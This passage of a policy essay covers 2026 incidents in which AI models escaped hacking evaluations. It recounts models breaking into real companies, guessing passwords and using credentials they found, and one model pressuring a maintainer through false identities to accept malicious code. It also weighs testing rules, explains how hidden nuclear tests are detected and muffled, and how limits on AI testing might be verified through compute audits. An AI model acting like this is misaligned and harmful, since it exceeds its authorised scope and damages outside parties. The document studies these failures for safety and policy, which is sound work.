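Three other developers had models in Irregular's faulty environment. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had broken into a real website with the same name as the fictional target. Meta said that a model had exploited a flaw in an outside service, and The Information reported that it had altered the victim's internal environment, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). In May, Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems, guessing passwords in one case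 and using credentials it found in a public repository in the other two, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). Google says the model stopped each time it identified the company as real. It reportedly took no information (Kerns, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, 2026).

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces its customers' disclosures to the same underlying problem, so the number of announcements makes independent failures look more common than they were. Still, one contractor's mistake affected four of the largest AI developers. A licensing system that approved only a handful of testers would make such shared failures more likely.

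Irregular shut down the faulty evaluation, expanded its manual review of what models do in tests, and created a team to challenge its assumptions about containment. Google has mentioned changes to Irregular's processes but has given few details. In August, US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked Meta what it had changed and called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose such incidents.

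### A government test with the internet left on

The British case was different because UK AISI had deliberately connected the models it was testing to the internet, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' filters. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

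In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It used several false identities to pressure one of the project's maintainers to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it concedes that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that alert people, rather than technical barriers, prevented worse outcomes.

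AISI had told the agents which networks they could attack, but not how they could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could solve the task only by going outside its limits. Other agents strayed even though they had everything they needed, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Its staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation. AISI is also adding monitors that can block an action during a run, as well as checks that each task can be solved within the agent's limits.

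The organisations took very different lengths of time to discover what their models had done.

| Case | Did the testers intend internet access? | How they found out | Time from the first attack to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | No, apart from installing packages | A security alert | About 10 days |
| Anthropic, first three cases | No | A review after OpenAI's disclosure | About three months for the earliest |
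| Anthropic, fourth case | No | A wider search of old records | About seven months |
| Google | No | Irregular told the company | Two to three months |
| AISI | Yes | A security alert | Three days at most |

Testers can't count on victims to notice intrusions either. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, but the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed nothing.

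Attacks were rare in most of these tests. Anthropic found six in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. But testers repeat their exercises thousands of times. If each run independently carries that risk, the chance of at least one attack in 10,000 runs is 1 − (1 − 1/23,500)^10,000, or about 35 per cent. The rate can also be much higher. In AISI's test, 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 led to unsanctioned actions, or about one in five. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because AISI counted actions less serious than break-ins and gave every agent a connection. Anthropic's low rate may be due as much to lack of opportunity as to the models' restraint.

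### Whether hacking tests should touch the internet

Since the attacks, Irregular has continued to argue that tests should be realistic. Criminals look up known flaws, download tools and search for leaked passwords, so a test without controlled internet access may underestimate what they could do with a model. If a company relied on such a test when releasing a model, the public would bear the consequences. The question is whether testers learn enough from live tests to justify the risk to outsiders.

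The testers learned little about the models' hacking skill from the summer's attacks. Irregular says that the site its customers' models attacked lacked several common security measures, so most leading models could have broken in. A simulated site with weak passwords would have revealed the same ability without hurting anyone. The attack on Hugging Face is a partial exception, because OpenAI regards it as evidence that abilities seen in simulations carry over to real companies.

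The attacks revealed much more about how the models behave. Anthropic's checks before release had not shown that Mythos 5 would act so recklessly, and the company had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has since built simulated versions of the incidents. In one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. But the newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. A simulated test can't establish what a model would do if it correctly concluded that its target was real. This is the best argument for some live testing, on systems whose owners have agreed.

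Supplying tools offline also takes care. OpenAI's package service was supposed to give its models software without internet access, but the models got out through it. Testers could copy the packages and web pages into the closed environment beforehand and then cut the link. The models would lack up-to-date information and might need something the testers had not copied, but those drawbacks seem acceptable for most tests.

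The developers have settled on a default of no internet access, with exceptions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. The only outside connection should be to the model. Anthropic will consider an exception if the testers can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its permitted scope. Before testing begins, the testers should have the model try to escape under close supervision and confirm that each task has a solution. OpenAI has said it will review how it handles requests for internet access.

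Anthropic also wants testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". This small change is sensible because a model that has been told there is no internet, and then finds one, has some reason to treat what it finds as part of the exercise. The instruction remains clear even if a configuration error gives the model access.

These rules would have dealt with the mistakes at Irregular and AISI more easily than with the escape at OpenAI, where staff already thought the environment was closed. For the most capable models, testers have to keep checking that the environment is isolated.

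### Five laws that restrict testing

Laws against hacking don't fit these accidents well. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and a company whose closed test leaks has not clearly done that. In several other fields, governments regulate the test itself.

| Rule | What it restricts | Who can still test | What followed |
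|---|---|---|---|
| Laws on child abuse images | Making or possessing such images | In Britain, testers whom ministers authorise, under a 2025 proposal | Developers held back from testing image models directly |
| US nuclear secrecy | Sharing weapons data with people who lack clearance | Government laboratories and cleared staff | The government tests AI models in classified settings |
| California's rules on driverless cars | Using the cars on public roads without a permit | Companies with a testing permit | Companies advance in stages and can lose a permit |
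| The EU's AI Act | Trying high-risk systems on the public | Companies with an approved plan | Little experience so far |
| US funding pause, 2014–17 | Federal money for certain virus experiments | Exempted projects and privately funded laboratories | Case-by-case review replaced the pause |

Laws on child abuse images come closest to forbidding a test. In Britain, the Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it a crime to make an indecent image of a child, including a realistic computer-generated one, and it has no general exception for safety research. A tester who asked an image model for such a picture and got one would commit the offence that the test was meant to prevent. American federal law has a defence for people who possess fewer than three images and promptly destroy or report them. That may help someone who comes across an image by accident, but not a tester who needs hundreds of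 attempts. Developers could still use indirect checks, such as whether a model produces legal pornography, but these leave doubt about whether it can produce child abuse images.

In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection bodies, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce this material. The testing would be subject to conditions meant to keep it secure. The foundation had reported 426 cases of AI-generated abuse material in the first ten months of 2025, up from 199 in the same months of 2024. Reports are an imperfect measure of how much exists, but people were evidently finding models that could produce these images while the law kept responsible testers from checking whether a model could.

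The US Atomic Energy Act restricts access to nuclear weapons knowledge, which limits what outside testers can do. A tester without clearance can't see the secret information needed to judge whether a model's answer is correct, and a correct answer may itself be secret. The government therefore has to do the most sensitive tests. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear warheads, began testing Anthropic's models in a classified environment in 2024. In August 2025, NNSA and Anthropic announced that they had developed a filter that identified worrying conversations about nuclear technology with 96 per cent accuracy in early trials.

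This arrangement allows the tests to be done while keeping the results secret, but independent researchers can't check them. It would also be hard to copy for hacking or biology, where much of the relevant knowledge is already public. Even nuclear secrecy has limits. In 1979 the US government won a court order blocking a magazine, The Progressive, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case months later, after a newspaper printed similar information.

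Since 2018, California's Department of Motor Vehicles has issued separate permits for testing autonomous cars with a safety driver, testing them without a driver, and deploying them. Companies that test the cars need $5 million of insurance or an equivalent guarantee, and must report collisions within ten days. Under the 2018 rules, a company with a testing permit could carry passengers but not charge them. Regulators can check whether a company charges for rides much more easily than whether it considers a journey a test. California therefore had less trouble with companies labelling deployment as testing than regulators would have if a rule depended on the purpose of an AI evaluation.

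The separate permits also let officials return a company to an earlier stage of testing without ending all its tests. In October 2023 a car operated by Cruise dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another vehicle knocked her into its path. The department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment, but the company could still test with safety drivers.

Companies may respond to limits on testing by leaving. In December 2016 Uber put self-driving cars on San Francisco's streets without a permit, arguing that it did not need one because a person was watching the controls. After California revoked the cars' registrations, Uber took them to Arizona, where the rules were looser. One of its test cars killed a pedestrian there in March 2018. The move alone does not explain the death, because the car had a safety driver and California also allowed such tests and had by then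 given Uber a permit. But a state that restricts testing can't be sure that testing will stop, and AI developers can move a test to another country more easily than Uber could move its cars.

The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a system goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. A company that wants to test a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, on real people must send a plan to a national authority. If the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, the company can usually proceed. The test may last six months and be extended once for another six. Participants generally have to give informed consent and may withdraw at any time, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

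These rules were not written for hacking tests, which don't try out a product for one of the Act's listed high-risk uses, but their principle would suit such tests well. A developer could test freely in a closed environment, but would need a plan, a time limit and the consent of those affected before connecting a model to anything real. None of the companies that the models attacked in 2026 had consented.

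In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused some gain-of-function research by stopping new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more transmissible in mammals through the air. It asked other laboratories to stop voluntarily. Researchers could still study natural strains unless they expected the work to make the viruses more dangerous in these ways. The pause initially affected 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health later let 10 of them continue.

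During the pause, officials commissioned a study of the risks and benefits. In December 2017 the government ended the pause and began to review proposals one by one before funding them, and by early 2019 it had approved two projects on H5N1 bird flu. In May 2025 a presidential order again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials wrote a new policy. A funding pause would do little to limit AI testing, because the companies that build the leading models pay for their own tests.

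### Licences and their conditions

Governments in these fields have generally allowed testing with permission rather than banning it. Only the laws on child abuse images left testers no practical way to work legally, and Britain decided that this was a mistake. Five examples can't establish a general rule, and nuclear test treaties show that states do sometimes ban tests outright. States banned nuclear explosions mainly because of the weapons and fallout that testing produced. California wants safe driverless cars and health officials want to understand dangerous viruses, so they have reason to allow some tests. Governments that want to know what AI models can do have a similar reason.

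A licensing requirement alone would not have prevented the attacks of 2026, because almost any licensing system would have approved both Irregular, which already worked for four leading developers, and AISI, which is part of a government. A licence would have helped only if it had conditions, such as proof before each test that the environment was closed, and someone had checked that they were met. California's insurance requirement might be worth copying, since an insurer that had to pay Hugging Face's costs would want to know how a model could reach the internet.

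A duty to report incidents would be simpler still. California publishes the collision reports it receives from companies testing driverless cars. Gemini broke into three companies in May 2026. Irregular told the developers about the problem in late July, but the public learned of the Google case only on 18 September, from The Wall Street Journal.

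## How monitors detect a hidden nuclear test

The public learned of most of the AI attacks of 2026 because the organisations responsible disclosed them. Governments that gave up nuclear tests wanted to be able to detect violations that nobody disclosed. Monitors can do this because a nuclear explosion shakes the ground far beyond the country that sets it off, and sometimes leaks gas that drifts across borders.

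The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna runs the International Monitoring System, a worldwide network of stations, to detect hidden nuclear tests, although the treaty is not in force. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a study by American scientists, gives the planned numbers of stations.

| Type of station | Number planned | What it measures |
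|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 50 primary and 120 auxiliary | Waves in the ground |
| Radionuclide | 80, of which 40 also measure xenon gas | Radioactive particles and gas in the air |
| Infrasound | 60 | Sound too low for people to hear |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound in the sea |

The network has 337 facilities, including 16 laboratories, and the CTBTO had certified 307 of them by February 2026. *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026) puts the network's detection limit at about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3 per cent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. That is half the one kilotonne its designers aimed for in the 1990s, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. The network detected all six North Korean tests.

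After detecting an event, analysts have to work out where it happened, whether it was an explosion, whether it was nuclear and who was responsible. The CTBTO detects and locates events, but the treaty leaves governments to decide what they were. Governments can also use their own satellites, aircraft and stations. The National Research Council considers the American system better than the international one, but much of what that system finds is secret, so the United States can't easily use it to convince others.

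### Shaking ground, sound and gas

An underground explosion sends two main kinds of wave through the rock. Compressional waves push and pull the rock in the direction they travel, and shear waves move it from side to side. Compressional waves are faster, so the delay between the two arrivals at a station shows how far away the source is. If compressional waves travel at 8 kilometres a second and shear waves at 4.5, a delay of 70 seconds puts the source about 720 kilometres away. Analysts find the location by combining arrival times from several stations.

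An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outward in every direction, which mostly produces compressional waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces stronger shear waves. Analysts therefore compare the strength of the two types of wave. They also estimate the event's depth, since many earthquakes start much deeper than anyone could place a bomb, and compare its waves with records of past events. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) found that the waves from a magnitude 4.8 event near Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, looked more like those of earlier earthquakes there than those of past nuclear tests.

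Weak signals are hard to separate from the constant background shaking caused by wind, waves and traffic. The standard software compares the average shaking over a short period with the average over a longer one and flags a sudden rise. Many stations combine readings from several sensors. With n sensors, a station can detect signals up to √n times weaker than a single sensor can, so 16 sensors give at most a fourfold improvement. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) describes a more sensitive method, which searches the records for waves with the same shape as those of a known event nearby. It can lower the detection limit about tenfold, but it works best close to the site of a suitable past event.

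Monitors use sound waves to detect tests in the sea and the air. Sound travels so well through the ocean that 11 stations are enough to monitor it, and the National Research Council reports that the network could detect an underwater nuclear explosion with a yield of one tonne. Infrasound stations pick up the pressure wave from an explosion in the atmosphere.

None of these waves can show whether an underground explosion was nuclear or chemical. The best evidence that it was nuclear is radioactive gas, especially certain forms of xenon. Xenon hardly reacts with anything, so it can seep through cracks in the rock and drift with the wind to a station hundreds of kilometres away. But it doesn't always escape, and xenon-133, one of the forms analysts look for, loses half its radioactivity every 5.2 days, so less than 2 per cent is left after a month. Some reactors and factories that make medical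 isotopes also release xenon-133.

### From magnitude to yield

For explosions in hard rock in geologically stable regions, seismologists commonly use this relation between magnitude, m, and yield in kilotonnes, Y:

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

A one-kilotonne explosion has a magnitude of 4.45, and one at the network's 500-tonne limit has a magnitude of about 4.2. Each whole step in magnitude means waves ten times as large. Ten times the yield adds only 0.75 to the magnitude, so the waves are about 5.6 times as large.

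North Korea's 2006 test had a magnitude of 4.08, according to *Distinguishing the aftershock sequences of the DPRK5 and DPRK6 underground nuclear tests* (2021). The relation converts this to a yield of about 320 tonnes, which agrees with outside estimates of less than a kilotonne. The result also suggests that the network can detect explosions smaller than its stated limit in some places.

The relation between seismic magnitude and explosive yield is approximate. Seismologists derived it mainly from explosions larger than a kilotonne, and it depends on the rock the waves pass through. An error of 0.2 in the magnitude changes the estimated yield by a factor of about 1.8. For a test of a few tonnes, the result is little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate.

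### Muffling an explosion in a cavity

In an ordinary underground test, the bomb sits close to the rock, and much of its energy goes into melting and crushing it. If the bomb is in the middle of a large cavity, most of the energy heats the air and raises its pressure instead. The walls bend slightly and spring back, and the seismic waves are much smaller. This is called decoupling, and the decoupling factor is how many times smaller the waves are.

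Very few nuclear explosions have tested the idea. In 1966 the United States set off a 380-tonne explosion, Sterling, in a cavity that an earlier test had left in a Mississippi salt dome. The seismic waves were about 72 times smaller than they would otherwise have been. In 1976 the Soviet Union tried it with 8 to 10 kilotonnes in a much larger salt cavity at Azgir, in what is now Kazakhstan. The waves were only 12 to 15 times smaller, because the cavity was still too small for an explosion of that size.

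Stations outside the Soviet Union probably detected the Azgir test. The National Research Council gives it a magnitude of 4.06 and reports that stations as far away as Canada recorded it. Kitov writes that it escaped seismic observation outside the Soviet Union, but the Council's account is more convincing because it includes a measurement.

Hiding a large test this way would pose serious practical problems. To fully muffle a five-kilotonne explosion in salt at a depth of 900 metres, a country would need a spherical cavity about 73 metres across, with a volume of roughly 200,000 cubic metres. It would have to dig the cavity and dispose of the material without being detected by satellite. Salt works best, but Lop Nur has no thick salt deposits. Hard rock has cracks that let gas out, and it muffles the explosion less, reducing the seismic signal by a factor of perhaps 20 to 40. An elongated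 chamber like a tunnel is easier to dig than a sphere, but Kitov estimates that it reduces the signal by a factor of only 5 to 10.

Decoupling also works less well on fast vibrations. In a calculation for a ten-kilotonne explosion, it weakens slow vibrations by a factor of 70, but those at ten cycles a second by a factor of only about 15. Nearby stations record these fast vibrations best, so a country has more trouble hiding a test when there are sensitive instruments just across its border. A new warhead would probably need a series of tests, and each test adds another chance of a mistake.

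The seismologists who advised the National Research Council concluded that countries of concern to the United States could not credibly reduce the seismic signals of 1 to 10 kilotonne explosions by factors of 50 to 100. The other method of hiding a test that the Council took seriously was "mine masking", which means testing where a mine regularly sets off large chemical explosions. However, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told the Associated Press that the monitoring network can't detect tests with extremely small yields inside underground metal chambers.

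### The disputed event of 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and used decoupling to hide it. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, describes this as the first time the United States had directly accused China of breaking its obligations as a signatory of the test ban. Floyd answered the same day that the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear weapon test at the time of the alleged test.

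Eleven days later another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from Lop Nur, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). In Geneva on 23 February he was a little more cautious, calling it a "probable explosion" (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026, *Nuclear Testing*).

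After Yeaw's first talk, Floyd said in a second statement that the network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, on the day of the alleged test. Both were far below 500 tonnes, and the data were not enough to assess their cause with confidence. The two statements are compatible, since a network that can't identify such small events can't rule out a small test. But the earlier one was easy to misread, and The Loop's *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control* treated it as disputing the American claim, when the CTBTO could neither support nor refute that claim.

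China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the accusation "unsubstantiated and entirely groundless" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on February 25, 2026*). The spokesperson said that China honours the moratorium on testing and accused the United States of looking for an excuse to test. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira note that China did not comment on the seismic events themselves.

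The relation between magnitude and yield gives a rough idea of what the event could have been. For an explosion without muffling:

log₁₀ Y = (2.75 − 4.45) / 0.75 ≈ −2.27

This gives about 0.0054 kilotonnes, or 5.4 tonnes. To allow for decoupling, commentators usually multiply this figure by the decoupling factor. A factor of 70 gives about 380 tonnes, still below the network's limit.

However, the shortcut may give too low a yield. Muffling makes the waves 70 times smaller, but in this relation the waves grow more slowly than the yield. An explosion needs 70^(1/0.75), or about 290, times the yield to produce waves 70 times as large. The same event could then have been a muffled explosion of about 1.6 kilotonnes. The National Research Council's estimate for Azgir also suggests a higher yield, since it gives a fully muffled one-kilotonne explosion a magnitude of only 2.4.

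| Assumption about the explosion | Decoupling factor | Yield by the shortcut | Yield if the factor applies to the waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| No muffling | 1 | 5 tonnes | 5 tonnes |
| A tunnel-shaped chamber | 5 to 10 | 30 to 50 tonnes | 50 to 120 tonnes |
| A large cavity in hard rock | 20 to 40 | 110 to 220 tonnes | 290 to 740 tonnes |
| A large cavity in salt | 70 | 380 tonnes | 1,600 tonnes |

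The last row is the least likely, because China's underground tests at Lop Nur took place in granite and other rock. Specialists' estimates also vary. The State Department's figure without muffling is 10 tonnes. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (Rombach, 2026) multiplies this by 20 to 40 to get 200 to 400 tonnes with muffling. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that watches for nuclear tests, told Brumfiel that the event could have been tens of tonnes without muffling, and hundreds of tonnes or even a kilotonne with it.

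Rombach argues that a yield of 200 to 400 tonnes suggests a nuclear test, because it would be unusually large for the chemical explosions and subcritical experiments that the treaty allows. This argument is circular, because the yield is only that high if China muffled the explosion, and the magnitude can't be used to tell whether it did. Without muffling, a few tonnes of ordinary explosive would produce the same magnitude, as the nuclear analyst Christopher Wright points out in Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026).

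The shape of the waves is better evidence. NORSAR found that the compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves, as in an explosion. But it had good data from only one station, and small earthquakes can look the same from a single direction. It concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

Rombach also sees the double signal as a sign of a nuclear test, because the cavity left by an explosion can soon collapse and cause a second tremor. But two small earthquakes can occur in quick succession too. Floyd's statement places the two events about 59 kilometres apart, whereas a collapse would happen in the same place as the explosion. Either the events were separate or the positions are wrong by tens of kilometres, which is quite possible with signals this weak. Such an error would also make it hard to tell whether the events happened at the test site. Rusten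 puts the published positions more than 100 kilometres from the site's northern edge, while Yeaw placed the explosion at Lop Nur.

Small tremors are common in the region. Kitov reprocessed the network's data for 21 to 23 June 2020 and found 30 events, 12 of them on the 22nd. Most happened at times of day that suggest mining or other industry. The CTBTO's regular bulletin lists only one event in the area on those days, which was too strong to be the alleged test. The bulletin for this region is reasonably complete only above about magnitude 4, so a small event's absence is not suspicious in itself. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing in satellite pictures that supported or disproved the allegation.

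So the public data can't show whether the event was an explosion or, if it was, whether it was nuclear. The accusation is worth taking seriously because China has few records of past tests, which gives it a motive to test, and it has been digging new tunnels and shafts at Lop Nur. But neither fact proves that it carried out a test on a particular day.

Better evidence may already exist. Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, told *Science* that China's earthquake network must have recorded the event from much closer, and that its data could settle the question. The United States may also have secret intelligence, such as air samples from its aircraft, but Yeaw would not tell Brumfiel whether it did. If the treaty were in force, other countries could ask for an inspection, and inspectors could look for a hidden cavity by measuring small changes in gravity and in how well the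 ground conducts electricity. A cavity might still be there after more than six years, but the xenon would be gone.

### Three inspections or seven

Governments argued about inspections long before the network existed. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to allow three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so both sides expected some suspicious events that only a visit could explain. As Daley points out, each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept; no seismologist had calculated either one.

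Suppose 50 unexplained events happen in a year, six of them hidden tests, and inspectors choose which to visit at random. With three inspections, the chance of catching at least one test is about 32 per cent. With seven, it is about 62 per cent. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious events. Still, seven inspections would not have guaranteed catching a test, and even three would have posed a considerable risk to a country planning a series of tests. The two sides also disagreed about how inspections should work, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

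The 1974 treaty, which capped underground tests at 150 kilotonnes, led to a different technical dispute, over how large Soviet explosions were. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* describes the treaty as stuck in the US Senate amid arguments over Soviet cheating. The dispute arose partly because the rock under Nevada weakens seismic waves more than the rock under the main Soviet test site, so a Soviet explosion measured roughly 0.4 higher on the magnitude scale than an American one of the same size. An analyst who ignored this difference would have mistaken a lawful 150-kilotonne Soviet test for one of about 500 kilotonnes. In 1988 each country let the other measure an explosion at its test site, which gave both a better basis for their estimates.

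Meanwhile, scientists had begun working together on a complete ban. The Group of Scientific Experts, which met in Geneva from 1976, spent two decades designing and testing a system for sharing seismic data. It ran three worldwide trials, beginning in 1984, 1991 and 1995, and much of what it developed went into the 1996 treaty. When serious negotiations started in 1994, diplomats already had a common account of what a network could detect. Daley takes this as evidence that joint technical work can come before a political agreement, but adds that the group was slow and had existing arms control institutions to build on.

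Despite the agreement among the scientists, the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2019), this was partly due to fear that other countries could hide small tests, but monitoring has improved significantly since. Robinson, Foster and Scheber (2012), in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, continued to raise technical and strategic questions after the National Research Council's favourable report.

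Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher, a historian of nuclear verification, to explain why such disputes last. Instruments have measurable limits, but politicians decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Opponents of a test ban could assume that a cheater would find the right rock, build a perfect cavity and leak no gas. Supporters could stress how difficult this would be and what would happen to a country that got caught. Both sides made technical claims, but neither side's standard for adequate verification followed from the science alone.

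A sensible standard for monitoring depends on what a country could gain from the tests it can hide. Liang reports the National Research Council's findings that tests below 100 tonnes are useful for safety and for simple low-yield weapons, while tests between 100 tonnes and one kilotonne could help improve implosion designs and develop compact weapons. A network with a detection limit of 500 tonnes would easily catch a full-power test of a thermonuclear warhead but might miss some of these smaller tests. Someone who mainly fears new thermonuclear weapons can reasonably call that adequate, but someone who fears small battlefield weapons may not. Anyone who insists on verifying every part of the treaty will never be satisfied, because the treaty bans even the smallest supercritical explosion.

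Governments can still reduce the uncertainty. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the American experiment in Nevada in September 2026 used chemical explosives in a tunnel to imitate a muffled nuclear test. The experiment could give analysts data they need on decoupling. Rusten recommends placing neutron detectors at the old test sites, where they could show whether an experiment had started a self-sustaining chain reaction. That would cover the very small tests that distant stations miss, but the United States, Russia and China would have to allow monitoring equipment close to secret weapons work. When the Biden administration invited observers from the other four established nuclear powers to the Nevada site, China and Russia declined.

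## What verifying limits on AI testing would involve

Seismic stations can detect a nuclear explosion in another country, but an AI test is just computation in a building that does a lot of other computation. Whether anyone could verify a limit on AI testing depends first on how much computation a test takes.

### The size of a test

When a model processes a token, it does about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter (another word for a weight), or 2 FLOP. In training, the software then works backwards through the model to find out how each weight should change. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, put the cost of this backward pass at about twice that of the forward one, which brings the total to 6 FLOP. So, roughly:

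training FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

inference FLOP = 2 × parameters × tokens processed

Some models use only part of their weights for each token, and the formulas count only these active parameters. Training a model with 10^11 active parameters on 2 × 10^13 tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A test in which it produces 10^9 tokens takes 2 × 10^20 FLOP, or 1/60,000 as much. Eight H100 chips running at a fifth of their top speed could finish the test in about a day and a half. The formulas leave out part of the cost of handling long texts, but including it would still leave the test using far less compute than training.

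Suppose inspectors audit as much computing as the training run used. They divide it into equal units, check n of them at random, and recognise any prohibited unit they check. If a prohibited test makes up a share q of the computing, their chance of detecting it is 1 − (1 − q)^n.

| Tokens in the test | FLOP | Share of the computing | Chance of finding it with 1,000 samples | Samples for a 95% chance |
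|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^7 | 2 × 10^18 | 1 in 6,000,000 | 0.02% | 18 million |
| 10^9 | 2 × 10^20 | 1 in 60,000 | 1.7% | 180,000 |
| 10^11 | 2 × 10^22 | 1 in 600 | 81% | 1,800 |
| 10^12 | 2 × 10^23 | 1 in 60 | Almost 100% | 180 |

By comparison, if a forbidden training run took up half the computing, five samples would find it about 97 per cent of the time.

Random audits therefore have a reasonable chance of catching a test once it uses somewhere between 10^10 and 10^11 tokens, and some tests are that large. With AISI's larger budget of 50 million tokens per attempt, a developer who set 100 hacking tasks and allowed ten attempts at each could use 5 × 10^10 tokens. An audit of a thousand samples would catch that test about 57 per cent of the time. Random audits would be best at catching the thorough tests that critics of elicitation worry about most, and would almost never catch a few dozen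 clever prompts. A large developer also does much more computing than one training run requires, which lowers all these chances.

Shavit proposed random inspections of this kind for large training runs in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would save a copy of the weights in its memory at random moments, on average once every ten days, and inspectors would examine a sample of chips. Shavit estimated that, with 10 million chips in the world, 232 inspectors would have a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of 10^25 FLOP within a month of its end. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

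The method would do little to detect a small test. At full speed, a single H100 could process a billion tokens in 2.3 days, with only about a 21 per cent chance of saving a copy of the weights in that time. That copy would also match the weights the company uses to serve its customers, because a test doesn't change them.

### Tools for watching chips

Nearly all the verification tools that researchers have proposed are meant for training runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Inspectors would have to check that declared computing was what the owner claimed and that none went undeclared.

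Verification would naturally start with an inventory of chips, because very few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, and that a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them. Governments could therefore track new chips from the factory. Existing chips are harder to track. Public information links 15.7 million of the roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, but perhaps a million would still be unaccounted for.

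Satellites can help find large data centres. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. These size thresholds assume that owners aren't trying to hide their sites. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

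Even a perfect search for large sites would miss small tests. MIRI's draft would leave clusters of up to sixteen H100s unmonitored, and a cluster of that size could run 50 tests of a billion tokens each in a week.

Inside a known site, inspectors could use records made by the chips themselves. In hardware attestation, a chip uses a secret key to sign a record of the program it ran, so a remote inspector can tell if someone has altered the record. Companies already use some forms of attestation for ordinary security. But Shavit warns that an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat these protections, so inspectors would also have to examine chips for signs of tampering. Alternatively, separate devices could record the data passing between chips or the power they draw.

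| Tool | What it could show | Readiness in 2025 and 2026 | Could it reveal a small dangerous test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Who owns the chips | Feasible for new chips, incomplete for old ones | No |
| Satellite images and electricity records | Where large sites are | Useful above about 10 megawatts | No |
| Power sensors | Whether a chip is training a model | Trials on single chips, simulations of whole sites | No |
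| Tamper-evident logs and attestation | Which program and model ran | Basic features on sale, secure versions still need research | Only if the records include the text |
| Repeating a sample of the work | Whether the owner's records are true | Works on Nvidia chips under some conditions | Only if the sample includes the test |
| Interviews and staff reports | What people were working on | Available now | Sometimes |

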